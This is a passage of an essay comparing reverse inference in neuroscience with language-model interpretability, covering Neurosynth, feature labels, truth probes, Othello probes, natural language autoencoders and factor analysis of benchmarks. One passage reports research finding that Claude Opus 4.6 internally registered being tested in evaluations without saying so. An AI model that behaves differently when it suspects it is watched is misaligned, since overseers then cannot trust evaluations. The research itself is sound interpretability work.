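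Neurosynth produces two brain maps for each term. The forward map shows where activity is likely if a study uses the term, and the reverse map shows where activity makes it likely that a study uses the term. The two can look very different. Separate studies had linked the front of the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, to pain, awareness of the body's internal state, noticing errors, sustained attention and the sounds of words. In 2013 Luke Chang and colleagues used Neurosynth to show that nearly every kind of task activates this region, but that its activity is most selectively associated with switching between tasks and holding back a response. They suggested that the region supports basic processes needed for any complex goal-directed task. That is close to the kind of general label Klein objected to, but the reverse map at least shows that the region's activity is better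 evidence for some terms than for others.

Neurosynth made it possible to estimate false-positive rates across much of the published literature. However, it estimates the probability that an article uses a word, not that a mental process took place. If a memory laboratory and an attention laboratory ran the same experiment and each described it in its own terms, Neurosynth would file the same activity under two different headings. Poldrack and Yarkoni found 99 abstracts that used the phrase "N-back working memory task". In this task, people compare each item with one shown a few steps earlier, and other researchers had seriously questioned whether it measures working memory. If a whole field misapplies a word, adding more articles to the database will make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

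The program also processes text crudely. It originally treated singular and plural forms as separate terms, so *Evidence Accumulation and Choice Maintenance Are Dissociated in Human Perceptual Decision Making* reduced words to their stems and added terms from the Cognitive Atlas. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* points out that Neurosynth does not distinguish increases in a region's activity from decreases. Averaging over thousands of articles reduces random errors of this sort, but not errors caused by habits that the articles' authors share.

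### Naming a feature from the texts that activate it

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they name a feature after the texts that activate it most. If those texts all concern fraud, they call it a fraud feature. If someone later sees the feature active in a new conversation and concludes that the model is processing the idea of fraud, they are making a reverse inference from a feature instead of a brain region.

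An invented example shows how badly it can fail. Suppose that a concept occurs on 0.1 per cent of tokens, and that a feature is active on 90 per cent of those tokens and on 1 per cent of the rest. In a million tokens, the concept occurs on 1,000, and the feature is active on 900 of them. It is also active on 9,990 of the other 999,000. The probability that the concept is present when the feature is active is

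900 / (900 + 9,990) = 0.083

When the feature is active, the concept is therefore present only about 8 per cent of the time. The Bayes factor is 90, about forty times the figure for Broca's area, but the concept is so rare that even strong evidence leaves it unlikely. To raise the 8 per cent to 90, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

The usual way of choosing examples can hide this completely. If the feature responds most strongly when the concept is present, the top 40 texts may all contain the concept. A researcher who reads only those texts would have no reason to suspect the 9,990 weaker activations elsewhere.

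A machine learning researcher can check a feature's label more easily than a neuroscientist can check a reverse inference. Neurosynth is limited to experiments that people chose to run and publish, while a model can process any amount of text and a program can record every activation. If the researcher can mark where the concept occurs in the text, they can count the false positives. The count still depends on which text they choose. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30 per cent of the features in one large autoencoder were active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text. The share fell to 15 per cent on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. A false-positive rate measured on news articles may therefore not hold for conversations or computer code.

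### Automatic labels and their scores

An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so researchers use language models to do it. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, from texts that strongly activated them. To score a label, they gave it to another copy of GPT-4, which predicted the neuron's activity on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only about 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. Some neurons may have scored low because they respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can describe well.

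Paulo and colleagues applied the approach to autoencoder features and examined how the choice of example texts affected the labels. They showed a language model 40 short texts per feature, at a cost of about $200 per million features. When they used only the most strongly activating texts, the labels were often concise and specific but did not fit the weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths made some labels too broad to be useful. The invented example above shows why neither sampling method is a safe default.

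They also proposed scores that take less compute. In detection, a model uses the label to predict which texts in a set activate the feature. The set includes texts that activate the feature weakly, to catch labels that fit only the strongest cases, and texts that don't activate it, to catch labels that are too broad. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that identifies common words but misses their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

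A label can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about what the feature does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats a warning from Bills and colleagues that good predictions cannot distinguish a correct label from one that describes something merely correlated with it. A label that describes a correlate may fail when the texts change. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a test in which they intervene on the feature and check whether the label fits the text the model then produces. One feature made the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description, so a label based only on those texts would have missed the feature's clearest effect.

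Some newer methods label features without using example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. A poor choice of examples can't distort such a label, but it is still a prediction about when the feature will be active and what it will do, so it needs the same tests.

### Truth and negation

Both fields also make reverse inferences from whole patterns of activity. In 2009 Poldrack and colleagues trained a classifier on some people's brain scans and used it to identify which of eight tasks other people were doing, with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But a high score is much easier to reach when there are only a few possible answers and the researcher chooses them. Probes have the same weakness, which has caused problems in attempts to find truth inside language models.

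Consider four statements about Paris.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Paris is in France. | Paris is in Japan. |
| Negated | Paris is not in Japan. | Paris is not in France. |

A researcher who trains a probe only on affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France" can't tell whether it detects truth or whether the city and country belong together, because the two properties always agree on those statements. They always disagree on negated statements. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, although Paris and France belong together. In 2024 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that truth probes failed to generalise to negated statements.

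Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions instead of one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) calculates them from the four kinds of statement. Let t₁ be the average activation for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and let t₂ be the same difference for negated statements. Then define

g = (t₁ + t₂) / 2 and p = (t₁ − t₂) / 2

so that t₁ = g + p and t₂ = g − p. The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while p reverses under negation. A simple probe trained on affirmative statements reads along t₁. When it is used on negated statements, the gap it finds between true and false ones is proportional to

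t₁ · t₂ = |g|² − |p|²

If p is longer than g, the result is negative, and the probe classifies true statements as false. Training the probe on both kinds of statement avoids this problem if the model has a general truth direction.

Whether a language model has a general truth direction, one that holds for both affirmative and negated statements, depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation at layer 7, while the general direction explained about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger. A probe at an early layer may fail on negated statements because the model has not yet combined the fact with the "not".

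The model's training also matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe, and *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this. In two models that had learned only to continue text, OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes trained on simple statements separated true from false negated statements in the wrong direction, with gaps of −1.28 and −1.43 standard deviations. After the models were trained further on example answers, the gaps became +0.69 and +3.05.

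Even before that further training, other probes could correctly classify every negated statement as true or false. Yet OLMo 2's answers reflected this information only weakly, and Apertus's answers tended to be reversed. Because the models largely did not use the information about truth that they contained, an accurate probe would have predicted their answers poorly.

### Whose disc is it?

Truth probes can succeed for the wrong reason, and a probe can also do badly because the researcher's categories differ from the model's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line. The model received only lists of moves, never the board itself. The researchers then trained probes to tell from the model's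 activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, did poorly. More complex, non-linear probes succeeded, so the researchers concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the new labels, linear probes could decode the board almost perfectly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the original model.

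| Categories | Accuracy of a linear probe | Accuracy of a non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

*How High Is 0.6?* also estimates the accuracy one could get by recording where players placed discs and ignoring every flip. The linear probe for black and white scored below that baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks flips.

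"Mine" and "theirs" are the better categories because the rules are the same for both players. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, whichever colour the player has, so the model can use one procedure on every turn. A disc is black if it is "mine" when Black is to move, or "theirs" when White is to move. No weighted sum of ownership and turn gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour fails unless the model has already combined the two. Truth and negation have the same structure, since "not" reverses a statement's truth value just as a change of turn reverses ownership.

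Nanda and colleagues also tested the categories by steering. When they changed a square from "mine" to "theirs" in the activations, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it uses this information when it predicts moves. Black and white, though good categories for the board, are poor ones for describing this model's activations. The case also resembles the redefinition of mass in physics, where a property of the object alone became a relation.

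### Descriptions without a list of labels

Every probe depends on categories that a researcher chose. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, instead let a language model describe each activation in its own words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapt two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close.

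The researchers measure how closely their autoencoders reconstruct activations on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

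The method's descriptions still depend partly on borrowed vocabulary, much as Neurosynth depends on the words of neuroscientists. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries by another Claude model, which was told to describe what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's wording close to that starting point.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description may identify an activation without explaining what it does, much as a seat number can identify a passenger. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in a test of a publicly released autoencoder, and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known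 to be present, but the reconstruction score evidently reflects a text's gist far more than its details. In small artificial settings, the two copies even developed private codes, in which a false statement helped the reconstructor because both had learned to use it as a signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own systems, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction.

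The descriptions contained many false claims about the text being processed. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the errors with a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. They also found that longer training could make the descriptions worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction kept improving.

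Still, the descriptions can reveal information that a model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing had a small model, Qwen3-8B, guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. It guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the errors.

Counting errors is harder when the description concerns a mental state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They found such signs in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests, and took this 4 per cent as an approximate false-positive rate. The signs appeared at a rate above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate fell when they made the prompts more realistic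 or steered the model away from the idea of a test, and rose when they steered it toward that idea.

Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The sessions came from ordinary use, but that does not show what the model believed during them. Researchers can check whether a text mentions France or who wrote an essay, but they have no independent record of when a model believes it is being tested, so they can't measure how often the description is wrong.

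## Evidence from behaviour: tasks, scores and lists of abilities

Poldrack could count false positives for Broca's area only because someone had already decided which experiments concerned language. Psychologists make such decisions by choosing tasks. Nobody can observe working memory directly, so a researcher picks a task that should require it and treats the score as a measurement. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what the test was designed to measure. If it is poor, researchers who scan people taking the test will attach the wrong word to a brain region, however good the scanner is.

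Psychologists have names for two common mistakes. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. The jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ.

Inhibition, the ability to hold back a thought or an action, illustrates the jingle fallacy. In *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?*, Noreen and MacLeod (2015) gave 87 people four well-known tests of it. In one memory test, people forget some material because they practise recalling other material. In the other, they forget material they try not to think about. The two behavioural tests ask people to name the ink colour of a printed word or to withhold a button press on certain trials. Both memory tests produced the expected forgetting, but people who forgot more in one did not tend to forget more in the other. Neither kind of forgetting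 was related to the main behavioural measures.

One example of the jangle fallacy involves how quickly a person can cancel a movement, which psychologists treat as a measure of response inhibition. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) found that this speed correlated with estimates of how long people take to perceive a signal and move a hand. Researchers who measured only stopping would have had no reason to doubt the name "response inhibition".

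No task requires just one process. In the flanker task, for example, people respond to a central symbol and ignore the symbols beside it. *A Hierarchical Model of Inhibitory Control* points out that several studies used this task to measure how well people ignore distractions, although other researchers attribute its effect mostly to competition between two possible responses. Researchers usually address this problem by giving several tests of a construct and checking whether the scores agree. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* recommends the same for macaques.

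### Do tests of working memory agree?

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Researchers often test one part of it, updating, in which new information replaces old. Tests of updating include the N-back task; the keep-track task, in which people remember the latest word in each of several categories; and the letter-memory task, in which they remember the last few letters of a list that could stop at any point. *Miyake Revisited* reports how these tests correlate with one another and with tests of other abilities.

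| Pair of tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Keep track and letter memory (both updating) | 0.29 |
| Keep track and N-back (both updating) | 0.20 |
| Letter memory and N-back (both updating) | 0.12 |
| N-back and a test of switching between tasks | 0.23 |
| N-back and a test of inhibition | 0.22 |

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of variation they have in common. Among the updating tasks, this was 8 per cent for the most strongly correlated pair and 1.4 per cent for the least. N-back scores also correlated slightly more strongly with switching and inhibition scores than with letter memory scores. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from the labels.

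Noisy tests could explain some of this. If a person's score changes a lot from one day to the next, it can't correlate strongly with anything:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is how closely people's scores on a test match when they take it a second time. The tasks that Eisenberg and colleagues studied had an average reliability of 0.45. If two updating tasks were that reliable, even perfectly related abilities would show a correlation of only 0.45, and an observed correlation of 0.12 would correspond to a true one of about 0.27. On this assumption, noise explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes low reliability as a major concern across the field, especially for tests of inhibition. Attention tasks that score accuracy, however, are more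 reliable than the traditional versions and correlate more strongly with one another.

### Cognitive control and its parts

Working memory is often listed as one part of cognitive control, the ability to direct thought and action toward a goal. In 2008 Fred Sabb and colleagues searched the literature by computer for the tasks and terms that appear alongside "cognitive control", and found no task associated only with that term. Researchers used the same tasks to study working memory, response inhibition and other constructs. The overlap remains in *Executive functions in adults*, a review of 176 computerised tests, which classifies 24 versions of one test as measures of both working memory and inhibition.

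Two years later Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues tested whether brain data could be used to distinguish the parts of cognitive control (described in Figdor, 2011, *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics*). They took imaging experiments from the BrainMap database that other researchers had labelled as studies of response selection, response inhibition, working memory or task switching, and tried to predict each label from the pattern of brain activity. The prediction worked particularly well for "response selection", the choice between possible actions. They concluded that this label probably names a real process, whereas labels that were harder to predict might refer to functions that exist "only in the minds of cognitive scientists".

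Figdor objects that a label for a mental process can also fail because laboratories apply it to a mixture of tasks. Two experiments called "Stroop" may differ in what people see or must do, and averaging their scans would blur the result even if the process is real. Researchers can't tell a bad concept from a badly tested one from brain data alone. The success of "response selection" might also be an artefact of a small sample. Figdor wants researchers to classify tasks systematically before they revise the list of mental processes. Later writers have developed this idea further.

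### The case of self-regulation

Self-regulation is the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals, and psychologists have linked it to school results, health and income. Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether it is a coherent construct. They recruited 522 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online work, and gave each of them 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires. They used both tasks and questionnaires to measure some constructs, such as impulsivity. They also measured personality, working memory and other things outside self-regulation, because including only supposed measures of a construct would reify it by taking its boundaries for granted. Within four months, 150 of the participants repeated all the tasks and questionnaires.

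| | Tasks | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Number given | 37 | 22 |
| Measures derived from them | 129 | 64 |
| Average reliability on repeating | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Average share of variation in life outcomes predicted | 1% | 10% |
| Largest share for any one outcome | 6% | 29% |

Task scores and questionnaire scores could not predict each other. Researchers often interpret one of the tasks, a fishing game, as a measure of risk-taking. People's scores on it had no relation to the risks they reported taking, but resembled their scores on tests of working memory and decision-making. This supports an existing suspicion that the game measures how well people judge the odds.

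The eight life outcomes summarised what people reported about their drinking, smoking, health, finances and so on. The tasks predicted these outcomes very poorly. Noise is not a good explanation, because the researchers combined the task measures into reliable summary scores. The questionnaires had modest success, but this may overstate their predictive value, because someone who knows that they drink heavily may describe themselves as impulsive for that reason. Different outcomes were also related to different traits. Emotional control was enough to predict mental health, while binge drinking was related to four other traits.

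Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct, and may be a label for many situations that share only a conflict between a desire and a goal. An online sample and self-reported outcomes are weak evidence for abandoning the category. The evidence for splitting it is much better, since findings from self-control questionnaires evidently can't be assumed to hold for laboratory tasks. Questionnaire measures of impulsivity and of attitudes to long-term goals did cluster together, so "self-control" may still be a fair summary of how people describe themselves.

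### How factor analysis works

To reduce so many measures to a few summary scores, Eisenberg and colleagues used factor analysis. The researcher gives many people several tests, calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. With a single factor F, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

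where scores are on a common scale, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and eᵢ is whatever is specific to the test, including noise. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to F, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

Suppose three tests have correlations r₁₂ = 0.56, r₁₃ = 0.48 and r₂₃ = 0.42. Then

λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.64

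so the first loading is 0.8, and the others come out at 0.7 and 0.6. The squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 64 per cent for the first test. With more tests, a program finds the loadings that fit best, and adds factors if one is not enough.

Several steps in factor analysis require judgement. Researchers have to decide how many factors to keep, for example by checking which are larger than those found in random data. If they keep two or more, they also have to choose a rotation, because the factors fit the correlations equally well whichever way the axes are turned, just as a city map is equally accurate whether its grid follows the compass or the streets. Researchers usually pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret, then name each factor after the tests with the highest loadings. As with naming a language model's feature after the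 texts that activate it most, the name may be misleading.

Eisenberg and colleagues found 12 factors in the questionnaires and five in the tasks. One task factor covered the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Three matched the parts of a standard mathematical model of quick decisions: the speed at which evidence builds up, the threshold it must reach, and the extra time needed for perceiving and moving. The fifth covered slower tasks that reward strategy, including tests of working memory. Working memory therefore had no factor of its own, but this is only weak evidence against it as a category, because the direction of each factor depends on the rotation the analyst chooses.

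### Differences between people and mechanisms inside them

A factor describes how individuals differ. If everyone has an ability to the same degree, it produces no factor, although some mechanism must underlie it. Nearly all adults can recognise their own front door, so a test of that ability would not correlate with other tests.

A pattern across people can reverse within one person. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy go together across people, but any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes.

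A strong factor can also appear when no single mechanism produces it, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at roughly 25/50 = 0.5. Factor analysis of many such tests will find one general factor, even though no single process is used in all of them.

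Memory scores and IQ tend to rise together across healthy people, but an operation ruined H.M.'s memory and left his IQ intact. Nobody could have predicted this from the correlation alone.

### One factor or several in language models

Researchers can apply the same method to AI by replacing people with models and psychological tests with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, which is the average of its ten squared loadings. The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

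Other researchers have found more factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues reported three in a set of 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Some tasks that look alike fell under different factors. For example, TriviaQA and GPQA both consist of questions and answers, but TriviaQA fell under long-document comprehension and GPQA under graduate-level reasoning.

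These results conflict less than they seem to. The 10 benchmarks in the 2026 analysis lean heavily toward science, mathematics and programming, while the 44 tasks also include summarising, dialogue and detecting bias. Maimon and colleagues also required their factors to be uncorrelated and rotated them so that each task would depend on only a few, which tends to split a general factor into several. They then had two language models name the factors. They don't claim that eight is the correct number, and they use "skill" only as a description.

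What produces the common factor is a separate question. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it often stands in for the size of the model. Larger models trained on more text with more computation get better at predicting text in a regular way, and their scores on many benchmarks rise together. Suppose that two abilities have nothing else in common. Let S be the model's size, on a suitable scale, and let the two scores be

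x = 0.9S + u and y = 0.9S + v

where u and v are unrelated. The scores then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 across models of different sizes, and not at all among models of the same size. Nothing comparable to S varies so widely among human beings.

Kearns tested this by fitting a statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In it, a language model's size affects its abilities, and its abilities affect its scores. The dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. The estimated abilities also outperformed an existing method, based on size and performance, at predicting results on benchmarks outside the original set.

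Training data can have the same effect as size. A company that collects more and better text will usually improve its model's mathematics, law and history together. If benchmark questions leak into that text, several scores may rise without any improvement in ability. Models are also less independent than people in a psychology experiment. The 60 models in Maimon and colleagues' study came from 24 families, and models in the same family often share data and design, so the sample provides less evidence than 60 independent models would.

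A general factor across models is compatible with separate mechanisms inside each of them, because factor analysis compares many models and doesn't examine how any one of them works. Han and colleagues found evidence of separate mechanisms when ablating the neurons most important for language within a model barely affected its reasoning.

### Human tests for machines

Haznitrama and colleagues thought existing benchmarks overlapped too much and adapted three psychological tests for models. One tests spatial working memory by having the player search boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already known to be empty. A person has to remember which boxes are empty, but the models received a full record of earlier moves in their context on every turn.

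The researchers argue that the test still measures the same ability, since working memory includes using information as well as holding it. Their results make this doubtful. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without the record and 0.98 with it, and they blamed most of their mistakes on forgetting. The adapted test leaves out what people found hard. Some models still did badly when the boxes appeared as images, so the score measures something, but "working memory" is a misleading name for it.

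The researchers also compared each test with an outside benchmark that should require the same ability. Scores on the box test correlated with a reading task at 0.43, and scores on a test of mental flexibility correlated with a task-switching benchmark at 0.24. With only 10 models, neither correlation can be distinguished from chance. A test of abstract visual patterns correlated more strongly with its benchmark, at 0.87, but that result came from only six models.

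### Two lists of ten abilities

Others have borrowed whole lists of abilities from psychology to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable and versatile as people. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The plan is to test AI systems and a representative sample of adults on the same unpublished tasks for each faculty, then report what percentage of the people each system beats.

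*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its abilities. The paper takes its ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built largely from factor analyses of human test scores. The theory arranges abilities in three levels, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, since superseded, scored 57 per cent. Both were strong on knowledge and very weak at storing new long-term memories.

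Burnell and colleagues argue for using human categories because psychologists have refined them over decades of experiments and because human ability is the natural yardstick for AGI. They say they are describing what a system can do, not how it does it, so they need not assume that it works like a brain. They also expect that some human abilities won't matter for AI, and that AI will have processes that people lack. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the evidence for the theory they use, which they call the most empirically validated model of human cognition.

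*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) contains a third list, with 14 domains drawn from textbooks and research on human cognition. The three lists differ on some basic points.

| | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One faculty, with learning separate | Three domains: working memory, storage, retrieval | One domain |
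| Attention | A faculty | No domain of its own | A domain |
| Speed | Measured separately | A domain | No domain of its own |
| Social abilities | One faculty | No domain of its own | Several domains |

Some of this reflects different purposes. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed, for instance, because it depends partly on hardware. But if Hendrycks and colleagues had merged their three memory domains into one, they would have had eight equally weighted domains, and memory would count for 12.5 per cent of the total instead of 30. A model with a weak memory would then get a higher score without having changed.

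A theory of how people differ may also not apply to AI. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises which abilities vary together across people, but AI models combine abilities differently. Fang and colleagues describe models that solve advanced problems but struggle with counting and simple symbol manipulation. It is reasonable to guess that a person who reasons well can also count, but the same guess about a model may be wrong.

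*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts from psychology of what makes a test of an ability valid. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the construct, meaning the ability being tested, must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because interpretability researchers have so far found mechanisms mostly for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and not for reasoning in general. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from a score, but this does little to define "reasoning".

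Freiesleben prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, which defines a construct by its place in a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. On this account, a test of reasoning is valid if its scores relate to memory, speed and other abilities as the theory predicts. Freiesleben would start from the network for human abilities, partly because people will read "reasoning" in its ordinary sense whatever a benchmark's designers intend, but accepts that the network for models may differ.

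The argument about ordinary meaning also gives a reason for caution, because a familiar word will encourage inferences that fail if abilities are related differently in models than in people. These relations are easier to check in models. Psychologists rarely get the same volunteers to sit dozens of tests, whereas a researcher can run another benchmark on the same models in an afternoon and see whether a score for "reasoning" predicts the result.

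## Categories derived from recorded activity

The lists of abilities that psychologists and AI companies use all began with tests that someone had designed and named. Some neuroscientists have proposed starting with brain activity instead. They would record it during many different tasks, look for patterns in the recordings, and define the categories from those patterns. If psychologists inherited a bad list from everyday speech, this method might produce a better one.

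### Neural reuse

Michael Anderson made the best-known case for this approach in his 2014 book *After Phrenology*. He started from neural reuse, the idea that brain circuits gain new uses through evolution and learning while keeping their old ones. For example, people who are good at telling which of their fingers someone has touched also tend to be good at mathematics. In 2013 Marcie Penner-Wilger and Anderson argued that the best explanation is a circuit that serves both abilities.

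If reuse is common, there is little point in looking for the one function of a region. Anderson and two colleagues instead described a region by its profile, which records how often it is active in each of many kinds of task. Suppose that a database contains 100 activations of each of two regions. Region A is active 25 times each in language, vision, emotion and movement. Region B is active 85 times in vision and five times in each of the others. If p is the share of activations in each of n kinds of task, a common measure of diversity is

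diversity = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log n

which is 1 for region A and 0.42 for region B. A region that served only one kind of task would score 0.

New categories come from comparing the activity profiles of many brain regions. Dimension reduction, which includes factor analysis, searches for a few underlying patterns that can be combined in different proportions to reproduce all the profiles. Anderson proposed that neuroscientists use such patterns to revise their list of mental constructs. The profiles still depend on existing words, because somebody has to label the experiments first.

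### An atlas that works on new experiments

In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues pooled scans from 30 studies, with 837 subjects and 196 experimental conditions. They described each condition with several terms. If people looked at photographs of faces and pressed a button with the right hand, the terms would include "visual", "faces" and "right hand".

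The study required two kinds of evidence to link a term to a place in the brain. For "faces", a spot had to be more active when people saw faces than when they saw places, objects or scrambled pictures. Its activity also had to help a program predict the term "faces", given the activity in the rest of the brain. The second requirement excludes areas such as the primary visual cortex, which responds to nearly everything people see.

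They then withheld three studies at a time, trained the program on the rest, and had it predict the terms for the withheld experiments. Over 100 repetitions it outperformed standard methods and Neurosynth, although it did poorly at identifying experiments that involved looking at digits. The test was demanding because the training data included none of the withheld tasks. The program did better on new people doing tasks from the training data, so some of what it learned was specific to particular experiments.

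Still, Varoquaux and colleagues took their categories from existing vocabularies, not from the data. Nearly all the terms came from the Cognitive Paradigm Ontology, a vocabulary for describing experiments, and "language" came from the Cognitive Atlas. Most of the terms name things people saw, heard or moved. The researchers left out higher-level processes because too few of the studies had them in common. The atlas links one part of the cerebellum to "calculation". Earlier work had linked that part to working memory, which mental arithmetic requires, but the program could not assign "working memory" because the term was not on its list.

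### Domains from 18,155 articles

Beam, Potts and colleagues, in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, went further in 2021. They collected 18,155 brain imaging articles and assigned the reported coordinates to 118 brain structures. They also searched the articles for 1,683 words and phrases about mental functions. For each pair of a term and a structure they calculated

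PMI = log [ P(term and structure) / (P(term) × P(structure)) ]

where PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If a term appears in 1 per cent of articles and a structure in 5 per cent, chance alone would put them together in 0.05 per cent. If they actually appear together in 0.2 per cent, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is the logarithm of 4. A positive value means that the two go together more often than chance predicts, however rare they are.

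A clustering program then sorted the structures into groups with similar associations. The researchers had to choose the number of groups, and tried every number from 2 to 50. They assigned each group the terms most strongly correlated with it, up to 25, and chose the number of terms that worked best for predicting the brain structures from the terms and the terms from the structures. They named each group, or domain, after the term most connected to the others.

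With six groups, the domains were memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022), a news article about the study, notes that none of them relates to emotion. The absence of an emotion domain depends on the number of groups.

| Groups requested | What happened to memory and emotion |
|---|---|
| 6 | One domain, "memory", includes terms for both |
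| 8 | Memory, centred on the hippocampus, and emotion, centred on the amygdala, are separate |
| 22 | Memory divides again, into recall and encoding, and into semantic and episodic forms |

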